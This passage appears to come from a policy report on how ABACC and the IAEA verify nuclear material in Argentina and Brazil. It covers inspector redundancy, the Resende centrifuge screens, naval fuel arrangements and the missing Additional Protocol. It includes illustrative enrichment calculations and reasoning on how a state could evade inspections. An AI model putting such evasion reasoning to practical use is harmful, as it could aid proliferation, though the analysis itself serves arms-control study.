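An added part can cause the whole system to fail. In Sagan's example, reproduced by Farnam Street, each extra engine on a jet can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided that two engines would be safer than three or more on its 777. An added guard who works for the attackers can likewise make a site less secure. An ABACC officer who leaked the date of an unannounced inspection could spoil it for the IAEA as well as ABACC.

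Unlike engines, people also know they have backups, and this changes how they behave. Sagan calls the result "social shirking", in which each guard relaxes because someone else is watching. The Quadripartite Agreement requires a version of this, since the IAEA has to take ABACC's inspections into account when it plans its own.

The effect of shirking can be large. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes an example from Sagan in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Six guards would be useless. Two are still better than one, because each fails 40 percent of the time and both fail only 16 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a lone guard. But if a shared cause blinds both guards 20 percent of the time, the earlier formula gives a joint failure rate of exactly 25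 percent. Shirking and the shared cause together cancel the benefit of the second guard, though at these levels neither would do so alone.

Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, thought Sagan's subtraction was too harsh. In his version, each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, so larger forces keep most of their strength. The two versions give very different results for six guards but similar ones for two, which are 84 percent effective in Sagan's version and 87 percent in Bunn's. For two inspectorates, how much they share therefore matters more than whether Sagan or Bunn is right about shirking.

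Economists have found the same problem in theory. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a model in which adding backups makes a system less reliable, even when money is no constraint, because its members leave the work to each other. Joint audits, in which two firms audit the same company's books, are a closer comparison, especially when one firm is big and the other small, like the IAEA and ABACC. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014) shows mathematically that such a pairing can make the evidence less precise, again because of free-riding.

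The evidence from real audits is less clear. IFAC's *Joint Audit*, a briefing from the international accountants' federation, judges that too little is known about how joint audits affect quality to settle the argument. It estimates that, except for the very largest companies, auditing costs 10 to 28 percent more in France, where large companies use joint audits, than in Britain. Joint auditors also sign one opinion together, while ABACC and the IAEA must each reach their own conclusions. An inspectorate that left the work to the other would still have to issue a conclusion, although outsiders would probably not learn how little work it had done.

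Sagan's remaining worry is that people who trust a backup take bigger risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might keep a rubber seal in its booster rocket from closing properly. Managers dropped their objections to the launch after an official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold stiffened both seals.

Something similar could happen if governments treat having two inspectorates as a reason to ask for less. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil has argued that the mutual inspections are a substitute for the Additional Protocol. But a second inspectorate at declared plants does not by itself reveal undeclared ones.

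In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. When hiring outran the managers' ability to control their recruits, security rose at first and then fell, because the force became easier to infiltrate. The managers responded by hiring more guards. Shirking made matters worse. Overconfidence left the force more exposed to infiltrators but did not cause a collapse. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but not how often adding guards reduces security, because Ghaffarzadegan built the mechanisms into the model.

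### The case for overlap

The older view of redundancy was much more hopeful. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the political scientist Martin Landau's classic argument that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts. Landau relied on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that enough redundancy can make a system of unreliable components reliable. The benefit grows quickly with each added component, but only if the components don't all fail together.

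Bunn gives reasons why people might work better with a backup. One is that a larger guard force can apply a two-person rule, so that nobody is ever alone with something dangerous. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Joint inspections have much the same effect, because an inspector who wanted to ignore an empty drum would have to do so in front of a colleague from another agency, who might also notice an honest mistake, such as a misread label.

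Bunn also says that a stronger force might give guards the confidence to stay and fight. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. An ABACC inspector on loan from a fuel plant may likewise be more willing to challenge a powerful operator when an IAEA inspector is asking the same question.

Two inspectorates may also deter a diverter who doesn't know exactly what they share. In the example with c at 0.1, the real chance of detection is 89 percent, but a government that believed the verifiers were fully independent would put it at 96 percent. The extra deterrence would be weaker in Argentina and Brazil than elsewhere, because officials there help run one of the inspectorates and know much about the overlap.

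Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy largely irrelevant to protecting nuclear sites. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis doubted that guards were redundant in the engineer's sense, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. ABACC and the IAEA are redundant only for some tasks. Either can count drums or analyse uranium, so if one stopped working, the other could replace most of its measurements. But only the IAEA can take a case to the Security Council, and only ABACC sends inspectors whose own country would be threatened by a violation.

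Bunn pointed out that nobody had public data on how strong Sagan's effects were, and proposed measuring them in exercises. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with weapons like those used in laser tag. ABACC and the IAEA could run a comparable exercise in which an operator, with both governments' permission, plants 20 errors among its drums and records. The two agencies would inspect separately and compare findings only at the end.

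Suppose ABACC and the IAEA each found 16 of the 20 planted errors. If both missed the same four, the second inspectorate would have added nothing. If the IAEA found the four that ABACC missed, together they would have caught all 20. The agencies would need to repeat the test at several plants before trusting the result. They would also need to keep the timing secret, because inspectors who knew that errors had been planted would look harder than usual. Bunn noted that guards, similarly, know when a mock attack is under way.

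## How do the verifiers check what a state wants to keep secret?

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant. It is now negotiating how inspectors will check the fuel for a submarine whose reactor design is secret. A government might hide such things to protect its technology or to conceal a violation, and inspectors have to determine which reason applies without seeing everything.

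### The clauses that protect secrets

Article 4(d) of the Quadripartite Agreement, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, requires the IAEA to preserve technological secrets. Article 7(b) lets the IAEA ask only for the minimum information it needs. Under Article 5, only the Board and staff whose duties require it may see what inspectors learn within the IAEA.

Under Article 7(c), a country that considers a plant's design information particularly sensitive can ask the IAEA to study it on the country's premises or at ABACC's. The IAEA gets no copy, but the documents must remain available for it to examine again. An inspector who notices an unexpected pipe can therefore check the drawing again, but an analyst in Vienna would have to travel to see it or rely on a colleague's memory.

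Under Article 44(b), a country can ask, through ABACC, for a special material balance area around a sensitive step in the process. Inspectors then measure everything that enters and leaves the area, much as they would for a whole plant, and don't need to study the equipment inside. At especially sensitive installations, the IAEA can also choose its measuring points to protect secrets. The article also requires the size of an area to be related to how accurately inspectors can establish its material balance, which is an argument against drawing the boundary around a large part of a nuclear complex.

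This works best if little material stays inside the boundary. It suits centrifuges because they hold only a thin gas, so nearly all the uranium is in cylinders outside the machines, where inspectors can weigh it. It would work badly for a room that held tonnes of powder for months, since inspectors would have to rely on the operator's statement of how much was there.

On routine inspections, Article 74 gives inspectors access only to the plant's records and to "strategic points" agreed in advance. Under Article 74(d), ABACC can conclude that unusual circumstances call for tighter limits on the IAEA's access. The two agencies must then promptly find another way for the IAEA to do its job, and the IAEA's director general must report each such arrangement to the Board of Governors.

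In the IAEA's standard agreement, the government decides whether it needs tighter limits. Giving this decision to ABACC could prevent abuse, but only if ABACC is willing to refuse. The country making the request appoints half of ABACC's Commission, and the other half is appointed by a neighbour that also has enrichment plants and may want to make a similar request later.

None of these clauses lets a country withhold so much that the IAEA can't reach a conclusion, because the Board can still act against a country whose material the IAEA can't verify. In practice, the two sides have to negotiate how much access is enough.

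### The screens at Resende

Brazil's state nuclear company, INB, built its commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges supplied by the navy. By late 2003 the IAEA was negotiating with Brazil over how to inspect it. In February and March 2004, Brazil refused to let inspectors see the equipment. Those who visited found that Brazil had hidden large parts of the plant behind walls and under coverings. The dispute became public that April.

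Brazil said it was protecting proprietary information. Its navy had begun developing its own centrifuges in 1979, after the Netherlands blocked a plan for West Germany to supply the technology. An expert can learn a lot from a centrifuge's size and shape, and some IAEA inspectors come from countries whose companies sell enrichment. Brazil had spent heavily on its design, so it had a plausible reason to keep the design hidden.

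Critics abroad wondered what else the screens might hide. Some suspected the design drew more on foreign technology than Brazil admitted. A more serious concern was that Brazil might be able to enrich uranium further than it had declared. The IAEA was also investigating Iran's centrifuges at the time, and making an exception for Brazil would make it harder to refuse Iran the same. Brazil's history added to the suspicion, because it had developed these machines in a secret programme and had misled Argentina about the shafts at Cachimbo.

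Brazil and the IAEA agreed in principle in November 2004 on an arrangement meant to allow credible inspections while protecting what Brazil considered commercially sensitive. The full technical terms are not public.

ABACC had a formal part in working out the details, because Article 37 of the Quadripartite Agreement requires ABACC, the country and the IAEA to agree on the detailed rules for a plant. The specialists from both countries who endorsed the inspection plan in July 2005 were also working at ABACC's request. The Argentines' approval is some evidence that the plan was sound, since their country would have been the first to suffer from a Brazilian bomb. But Argentina also had its own enrichment technology to protect, which gave them a reason to sympathise with Brazil.

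### Checking the machines from outside

Inspectors can learn a lot about an enrichment plant without seeing its centrifuges, because uranium that goes in has to come out. Two equations must balance:

F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

F, P and W are the weights of uranium in the feed, the enriched product and the depleted waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and sample the gas to check all six figures.

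A hypothetical enrichment plant receives 10,000 kg of natural uranium a year. Its product contains 4 percent uranium-235 and its waste contains 0.3 percent. The equations give 1,111 kg of product and 8,889 kg of waste. The feed contained about 71 kg of uranium-235, of which 44 kg is in the product and 27 kg in the waste. If the operator had secretly made one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235 would be missing. That is more than a third of the uranium-235 in the feed, far too much to be measurement error.

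A careful operator would therefore leave the declared uranium alone and enrich an unrecorded cylinder between visits.

How long that would take depends on the plant's capacity. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which they calculate as

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The invented plant does about 5,900 SWU a year. To make one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment, it would need:

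| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 11 months |
| Uranium at 4 percent | 750 kg | 1,400 SWU | 12 weeks |
| Uranium just under 20 percent | 130 kg | 440 SWU | 4 weeks |

These figures assume that the operator leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste when starting from natural uranium and 0.7 percent otherwise, and loses nothing in changing over the machines. Resende is larger than the hypothetical plant. By 2018 it could make about half the fuel the Angra 1 power station needs in a year, so the times there could be much shorter.

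Unannounced inspections are meant to catch this kind of cheating. If inspectors make n visits a year on random dates, the chance that at least one falls within a secret run of L weeks is

1 − (1 − L/52)^n

If Brazil's enrichment plants had shared 2024's fifteen unannounced inspections equally, each would have had five. At that rate, the chance that at least one visit falls during a twelve-week run is 73 percent, but it drops to 33 percent for a four-week run. The visits are also less of a surprise than they could be, because Article 82 of the treaty requires the IAEA, whenever practicable, to tell ABACC and the country the general periods in which it expects to inspect.

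Surface wipes can expose a secret enrichment run even after it has ended. Enrichment plants leak minute amounts of uranium, and a particle enriched to 90 percent has no innocent explanation in a plant declared to enrich to 4 percent. Staff could clean up before a visit, but they would have to cover every surface inspectors might wipe, which is harder at short notice.

Seeing the centrifuges would be of limited use to inspectors, because a machine looks the same from outside whether the gas in it is enriched to 4 percent or 90, and an operator could reach high enrichment by feeding the product back through the same machines several times. It would still help them count the machines, estimate the plant's capacity and spot extra pipes that bypassed the measuring points. They need to know the capacity to judge how often to visit. If the screens led them to underestimate it by half, a run they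 expected to take twelve weeks would take six, and the chance of catching it in five visits would fall from 73 to 46 percent.

Brazil could reasonably hide the design of its centrifuges, but not their connections to the rest of the plant. Inspectors can measure what flows out of a screened area if they can follow every pipe that leaves it. If the screen also covered the pipes, they would have to rely on the operator to tell them where the uranium went.

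### Did ABACC's inspectors see more?

There is no public evidence that ABACC's inspectors saw more of the centrifuges than the IAEA's did. The two agencies inspect the plant together, so any screen normally blocks the view of both. The Quadripartite Agreement doesn't give ABACC's inspectors a right to look behind the screens.

Brazil's argument about protecting commercial secrets applied at least as strongly to ABACC as to the IAEA. The inspectors ABACC sends to Resende come from Argentina's nuclear industry, so they would have posed a greater risk to those secrets than an IAEA inspector from a country without centrifuges.

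ABACC may know more than the IAEA from documents. Article 7(c) lets the IAEA examine sensitive design information on ABACC's premises, so ABACC's staff may have files in Rio that the IAEA can read only by visiting. The permanent Brazilian officers may also know the plants from their earlier careers. But neither advantage is a substitute for an Argentine inspector seeing the equipment. On this evidence, ABACC did not provide a second view of the machines, and its main contribution was to negotiate and review the terms on which both agencies would work without seeing them.

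### What Article 13 lets a country do with submarine fuel

A submarine is harder to inspect than an enrichment plant because it may spend weeks at sea, and details such as how long it can run at full power are military secrets. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't ban nuclear engines, and Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement sets out special procedures for nuclear material used to propel "any vehicle, including submarines and prototypes".

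The country first informs the IAEA of the project through ABACC. It must make clear that the project breaks none of its earlier promises to the IAEA about particular plants or materials. It must also promise that nobody will use the material for nuclear weapons or other explosives while the special procedures apply.

The country and the IAEA then negotiate an arrangement that must identify, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which the special procedures will apply. The country must also keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material and of any exports.

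The arrangement can cover timing, procedures and reporting. It can't involve "any approval or classified knowledge" of the activity, so the IAEA can't decide whether Brazil should have a submarine and has no right to learn how the reactor works. That limit can conflict with the duty to report the fuel's composition, which may reveal something about the reactor. The negotiators have to find a level of detail that lets inspectors account for the uranium without exposing the design.

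The special procedures apply only while the material is in use for propulsion. Normal safeguards return "as soon as" someone reintroduces it into another nuclear activity. Sending fuel to a reprocessing plant would clearly count. The wording is less clear about spent fuel in a naval store, which is no longer driving a submarine but may not have entered another activity. It is also unclear about new fuel, which might count as naval from the day it leaves the factory or only once it is in the reactor. The more of these stages the arrangement covers, the longer the fuel goes without ordinary inspection.

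ABACC passes on the notice but does not sign the arrangement, which is between the country and the IAEA. Article 13 gives Argentina no veto either.

### Brazil's talks with the IAEA

Brazil gave notice in a letter dated 10 December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023). Brazil proposed special procedures the following May, and talks with ABACC and the IAEA began the next day. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that the agency visited the relevant sites in late 2022 and presented its own outline of safeguards measures, adapted to protect sensitive information. It also reports four more technical meetings between May 2023 and November 2024.

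Much of this work concerns a prototype of the submarine's reactor that Brazil is building on land. ABACC and the IAEA have been visiting it during construction to check that it matches the declared design, which is easier to do before the operator closes up the walls and installs the fuel. Because parts of the design are secret, the two agencies and Brazil wrote a special procedure for these visits and tested it in September 2024. That month Brazil also gave them updated design information, which they need to plan later inspections. The IAEA has also proposed technical ways to protect secrets about the fuel for the prototype and the submarines, but has not published them.

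The IAEA also has sources outside the two countries. After press reports in March 2024 that France would continue to help with the submarines, the IAEA asked the French government for details. France replied that its work with Brazil, which began in 2008, concerned the submarine's conventional parts, and that it would continue to report anything the law required. A supplier's declarations can reveal a project that the buyer has described incompletely, and they reach the IAEA without passing through ABACC.

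The parties still had no finished arrangement in 2026. Brazil (2026) told the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in May that it was consulting regularly with both agencies, and no public announcement of an agreement has followed. Once the text is ready, the IAEA's director general will send it to the Board "for appropriate action". That phrase leaves open whether the Board will vote on the arrangement or only take note of it.

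The delay matters less than it might because the submarine is late too. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the first vessel is now due thirteen years behind schedule and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. But the prototype will need fuel before the submarine does, and Article 13 covers prototypes too, so the parties may have to settle at least some of the rules well before 2038.

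### What ABACC and Argentina do about it

ABACC is already doing more than Article 13 requires. Besides passing on Brazil's notice, it takes part in the talks and checks the prototype's design with the IAEA. Nobody has yet said publicly whether ABACC's inspectors will also check the fuel under the special procedures. If they do, Brazil will be letting Argentine engineers near the most secret part of a warship. If only the IAEA checks it, Brazil's most sensitive nuclear material will fall outside the mutual inspections meant to reassure Argentina.

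Argentina has shown little sign of alarm at Brazil's nuclear-powered submarine programme. Stephan Frühling writes in *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton, eds., 2026) that the programme has caused "few regional ripples". He attributes this partly to Brazil having far more people, wealth and military strength than its neighbours, including Argentina. If so, Argentina may be calm because it sees no point in competing, and its calm doesn't show that it has examined the safeguards and found them adequate.

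Argentina also accepted the principle long ago. Article III of the Bilateral Agreement preserves both countries' right to use nuclear energy to propel submarines and describes propulsion as a peaceful application. Analysts have listed Argentina among the countries that might want nuclear submarines, so strict rules for Brazil could one day bind Argentina's navy too.

### Australia's sealed reactors

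Australia is negotiating a similar arrangement under AUKUS, its defence partnership with the United States and Britain, using Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement. Article 14 is the IAEA's standard clause on the subject, and it suspends ordinary safeguards while the material is in a permitted military activity. Article 13 of Brazil's agreement replaces ordinary safeguards with special procedures. Brazil can therefore argue that its fuel never leaves safeguards altogether, although how much this means depends on what the procedures turn out to contain.

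The fuel and the industries behind it are very different:

| | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Low-enriched uranium | Highly enriched uranium |
| Source of the fuel | Its own plants | The United States and Britain, in welded units |
| Refuelling | Several times | Never |
| Enrichment at home | Yes, run partly by the navy | None |
| Regional inspectorate | ABACC | None |
| First submarine expected | 2038 | Early 2030s |

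Australia's fuel is closer to weapons material, but hard to get at. Removing it would require cutting open a highly radioactive welded unit, and inspectors would easily notice if a whole unit was missing. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) notes Australia's commitment not to enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel for a propulsion programme. If Australia did open a unit, it would have no declared plants to process the contents.

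Brazil's fuel would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb, but Brazil has the centrifuges to do that. Repeated refuelling also means more loose fuel assemblies and more trips between factory, dockyard and store. However, each refuelling lets inspectors compare the fuel that comes out with the fuel that went in, while they may have to wait decades to check the contents of a sealed unit directly.

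Australia gives inspectors more access around its submarine programme than Brazil, which has no Additional Protocol. In *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, the AUKUS partners reported that the IAEA had already taken environmental samples and used the wider access that Australia's Additional Protocol provides. The partners want the IAEA to be able to confirm both that Australia hasn't diverted any declared nuclear material and that it has no undeclared material, which is more demanding than checking the fuel alone.

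Both governments want to settle the technical details confidentially with the IAEA's staff. Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna opposed "parallel processes" for discussing these arrangements, which it feared would expose technical decisions to political pressure, in its statement on Brazil's programme, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Confidential talks make it easier for a navy to be frank, but other countries may not see the terms until it is too late to change them.

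More countries now want similar terms. In September 2026 South Korea formally told the IAEA that it wanted to open talks under Article 14 of its own agreement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). South Korea plans to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that it has American consent to use fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. The IAEA still classes that as low-enriched uranium, but the hypothetical plant could turn it into bomb material in a third of the time it would need for uranium at 4 percent.

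### The proliferation worry and Brazil's reply

The main worry is that a government could declare uranium as submarine fuel and then use the secrecy around the submarine to divert it. Suppose a submarine carries 3,000 kg of uranium at 4 percent and goes five years between refuellings. A quarter of that fuel would be enough for a bomb. If inspectors could check the fuel only when it was loaded and removed, they might discover the loss years after the state had turned the uranium into bomb parts.

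Removing fuel from a working reactor would be difficult, and the submarine would probably perform worse without it. Spare fuel on shore would be easier to divert, so it matters whether the special procedures cover it. Inspectors could also watch the crew load measured fuel, seal the reactor compartment, and check the seal whenever the submarine was in port. They could then tell whether anyone had opened the compartment without learning anything about the reactor. The navy would have to agree to allow the visits and to explain each time its engineers broke the seal for repairs.

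Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues that exempting naval fuel and reactors from full safeguards creates a two-tier system and breaches the principle that the same rules apply to everyone. Even if Brazil and Australia are honest, a less trustworthy government could later demand whatever secrecy they obtain. This objection is serious if the arrangement is lax, but weaker if it tracks the fuel throughout, because a government that copied such terms would have to accept the same checks.

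In September 2025, Brazil's energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, said the country might one day need nuclear weapons for its defence. Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* (2025) reports that he presented this as a long-term question, not an immediate change of policy. One minister's remark is poor evidence of a plan to build them, but it shows why other governments want an arrangement that would still work if Brazil's policy changed. A submarine programme lasts for decades, under many different ministers.

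In its May 2026 statement, Brazil replied that the programme "does not pose proliferation risk". It said that its constitution renounces nuclear weapons, that the submarine will carry only conventional arms, and that the fuel will be low-enriched. It also argued that the safeguards system expressly provides for naval propulsion, so Brazil has a right to use that provision. The plants that will make the fuel are already under ABACC and IAEA safeguards.

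Brazil is right about the law, and its choice of low-enriched fuel adds months to any attempt to make a bomb. But that extra time helps only if inspectors discover the diversion before it runs out. Inspections at the fuel factory can't show what happens after the navy takes delivery. Brazil says the special procedures will let the IAEA keep giving assurance that nobody has diverted the fuel. That will depend on how often inspectors may check the fuel between the factory and the spent-fuel store.

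## Can the two verifiers find undeclared nuclear sites?

Argentina and Brazil have promised to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, including any they fail to declare. But ABACC and the IAEA would have little chance of finding a secret enrichment plant through routine inspections, which cover only sites the two governments have declared.

### Why inspections start from declarations

The legal duty in Article 1 of the Quadripartite Agreement, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, covers "all nuclear material in all nuclear activities" on the two countries' territory or under their control anywhere. ABACC's mandate is just as broad, according to the United Nations.

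The inspectors' routine powers are much narrower. Article 70 lets the IAEA use routine inspections to compare reports with records, check the material under safeguards and look into the causes of any discrepancy. Its inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared plants. ABACC's checks also begin with the operators' accounts, so neither inspectorate would schedule a routine visit to a plant missing from those accounts.

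A hidden plant wouldn't need to take uranium from a declared one. Under Article 9, full safeguards begin only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Before that, the countries have to report only imports and exports. Brazil mines uranium, so in principle it could send ore concentrate to a secret plant. The uranium would legally come under safeguards once the plant purified it, but inspectors wouldn't know it existed.

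Inspections at declared plants still make a secret programme harder. Enriching natural uranium to make one significant quantity takes about 5,400 separative work units. If each centrifuge does five units a year, a figure chosen for illustration, a secret plant needs 1,080 machines to finish within a year. If it starts with 750 kg of uranium already enriched to 4 percent, it needs only 280. But that uranium has to come from a declared plant, and at the invented fuel plant, losing 750 kg would be a discrepancy of five standard deviations. Good accounting therefore gives a cheater a reason to build the larger hidden plant, which needs more equipment, electricity and staff and is easier to find if someone is looking for it.

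Routine inspectors might also find a secret plant by chance. For example, a worker could carry particles of highly enriched uranium on their clothes from the secret plant to a declared one. Suppose each inspectorate has a 2 percent chance a year of finding a hidden plant by such luck. Together they have at most a 4 percent chance, so a year without a discovery cuts the odds that a hidden plant exists by at most 4 percent, and ten such years cut them by only about a third. A second inspectorate adds little if it has the same access as the first.

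### Special inspections

Article 71 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets the IAEA go further by making a special inspection, either to check a report from ABACC about a possible loss or because it considers the information it has "not adequate" for its responsibilities. Article 2(a) extends those responsibilities to all nuclear material in both countries, so a well-founded suspicion about an undeclared building could justify a special inspection.

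Under Article 75, however, the IAEA must consult the country and ABACC, and both must agree before its inspectors can enter an additional location. If they refuse, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to arbitration. Arbitration would be slow, because each side has thirty days to name its arbitrators, who then have another thirty to elect a chair. In an urgent case, the Board can bypass these steps and call on the country to open the site without delay.

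If a country still refused, the IAEA could report it to the Security Council under Article 15. The article applies to material "required to be subject to safeguards", which includes uranium that a government should have declared but didn't.

The consultations would give a cheating government time to clean up. It could remove a few laboratory centrifuges in a weekend, but emptying a hall of a thousand machines would take longer and might leave uranium particles behind. So a late inspection could still be useful, especially if the IAEA had satellite pictures of the building from before the request.

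There is no public record of a special inspection in Argentina or Brazil. That is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because the IAEA has rarely used special inspections anywhere. It inspected undeclared material in Romania in 1992 at the invitation of the new government, and in 1993 it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, which refused. Requesting a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, so the IAEA needs strong evidence first, and it may struggle to gather that evidence without wider access.

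### What an Additional Protocol adds

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme, partly on sites next to buildings that the IAEA regularly inspected. The IAEA responded by drafting the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997.

A country with a protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material. The list includes uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no uranium, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. A government could still leave a secret centrifuge hall off the list, but it would also have to hide the factory that made the rotors or explain where the rotors went. Inspectors can check each extra declaration against the others.

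The protocol also gives inspectors a new kind of visit, known as complementary access, which doesn't imply an accusation:

| | Routine inspection | Special inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared plants | Other locations, if the country and ABACC agree | Any place on a nuclear site, as well as mines, workshops and some other locations |
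| Reason needed | None | A reported loss or inadequate information | None on nuclear sites; usually an unanswered question elsewhere |
| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | After consultations | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site |
| Available in Argentina and Brazil | Yes | Yes | No |

Complementary access gives the IAEA only a limited right to search a country. At a location the government hasn't declared, inspectors may be able to take only environmental samples, and the IAEA normally has to give the government a chance to explain the problem before they visit. A country can also cover sensitive equipment during a visit, much as Brazil did at Resende, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

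The visits are most useful when the IAEA already has some idea of where to look. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how its staff work this out. For each country, they identify the routes it could take to obtain bomb material, using declared plants, secret ones or both. They estimate how long each route would take and concentrate on those that take two years or less or involve the most sensitive material. For secret plants, they use a model facility with standard processing times, which experts from several countries, including Brazil, helped to define. They then set targets for detecting each step.

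By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of this method to write or update inspection plans for 45 countries. All 45 had an Additional Protocol, so Argentina and Brazil were not among them.

The IAEA can do some of the searching without an Additional Protocol. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua, and it doesn't need permission to buy images of Brazil. It can also study trade data and scientific papers. But if an image shows an odd building with a heavy power line, the IAEA can only ask Brazil about it or request a special inspection. With a protocol, it could take intermediate steps before making a public accusation.

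Even a determined investigation can take decades. In June 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had belonged to a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. It still couldn't determine whether the nuclear material from those sites remained outside safeguards.

### Two kinds of clean result

The narrower of the IAEA's two yearly conclusions is that declared material remained in peaceful use, which the agency can establish by checking accounts, seals and drums. The broader conclusion covers all of a country's nuclear material, and to reach it the IAEA must also have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. It draws the broader conclusion only for countries with an Additional Protocol.

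Neither Argentina nor Brazil has an additional protocol in force. In 2026 the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear policies, was still urging Argentina to conclude one. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from June, congratulates the countries that had brought protocols into force since the start of 2025, and neither Argentina nor Brazil is among them. The two are unusual among the 47 countries that had no protocol in force in mid-2025, because most of the others have little nuclear industry. Of the countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars from having nuclear weapons, only Argentina, Brazil and Iran have enrichment plants but no protocol in force.

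For 2024, the IAEA drew only the narrower conclusion about the 31 countries that had a full safeguards agreement and no protocol but were open to proper checks. Argentina and Brazil belong in that group. For 2025, according to the European Union, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating another 63 that had protocols. Without a protocol, Argentina and Brazil could not have been in either group, so the narrower conclusion was again the best they could receive. The European Union's statement mentions problems in Iran and Ukraine but none in South America.

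Signing a protocol doesn't immediately bring the broader conclusion, and 63 countries are still under evaluation. Morocco's protocol entered into force in 2011, but 2024 was the first year for which the IAEA drew the conclusion there. Countries can also lose it, as Ukraine did. The IAEA again couldn't draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because the war kept inspectors from checking some declared material. If Brazil accepted a protocol now, it might wait years for the broader conclusion.

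### Why Brazil hasn't signed

Brazil's best-known argument is about fairness. Brazil considers that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate disarmament. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, it ruled out accepting further restrictions under the treaty until they made progress on disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American think tank, found the same complaint in many South American countries.

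This is a reasonable position in a negotiation, but it does not affect whether inspectors could find a hidden plant. It has also produced little disarmament so far. Brazil's refusal denies assurance to Argentina and other neighbours as much as to the nuclear powers, although Argentina has rarely complained.

The second argument is that Brazil already does what the law requires, because the Quadripartite Agreement satisfies its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Additional Protocols are voluntary. The European Union calls the combination of a full safeguards agreement and a protocol "the current verification standard" under the treaty. Brazil is right that it has no legal duty to sign a protocol, but inspectors need one to look for anything Brazil has failed to declare under its existing obligations.

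Brazil's third argument is that ABACC's mutual inspections already provide additional assurance. ABACC (2025) describes them as part of a "robust and independent" system. Critics reply that extra checks on declared plants can't replace access to other places. The critics have the stronger case, because ABACC's inspectors also work from declarations. A protocol could be unnecessary only if Argentina had some other way of finding a secret plant in Brazil.

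Industrial secrecy is probably another reason. In a University of Brasília dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008, Costa found that Brazil came to put technological autonomy first, while Argentina wanted better access to foreign markets. Both rejected the protocol. It would require Brazil to tell the IAEA where it makes centrifuge parts, and might let inspectors visit the workshops. Brazil had fought to keep even the finished centrifuges behind screens, so this would be a large concession.

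Argentina has more to gain than Brazil from signing the Additional Protocol, since it exports research reactors and wants customers and suppliers to trust it. But signing without Brazil would open Argentina's sites to more inspection than Brazil's and upset the parity their partnership depends on. Each country's reluctance therefore makes it easier for the other to delay signing.

A more relaxed view is that a secret bomb programme in South America is too unlikely to justify the trouble. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2016 that reasons for any country in the region to seek a military nuclear programme were "close to non-existent". This lack of motive is probably the best reason to believe that Brazil has no hidden plant, better than any number of routine inspections. But motives can change faster than an inspection system, as the Brazilian energy minister's 2025 remark about nuclear weapons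 suggests.

At ABACC's thirtieth anniversary in 2021, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called for an updated approach. Grossi is an Argentine diplomat, but the agency he led would gain from wider access. One option would be a joint protocol under which ABACC helps to collect the declarations and takes part in the visits, as Euratom does in some of its member states. That would preserve parity and give ABACC a larger role. It would not address Brazil's complaint about disarmament, and Brazil would still have to trust Argentine inspectors near its centrifuge workshops.

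### The exporters' exception

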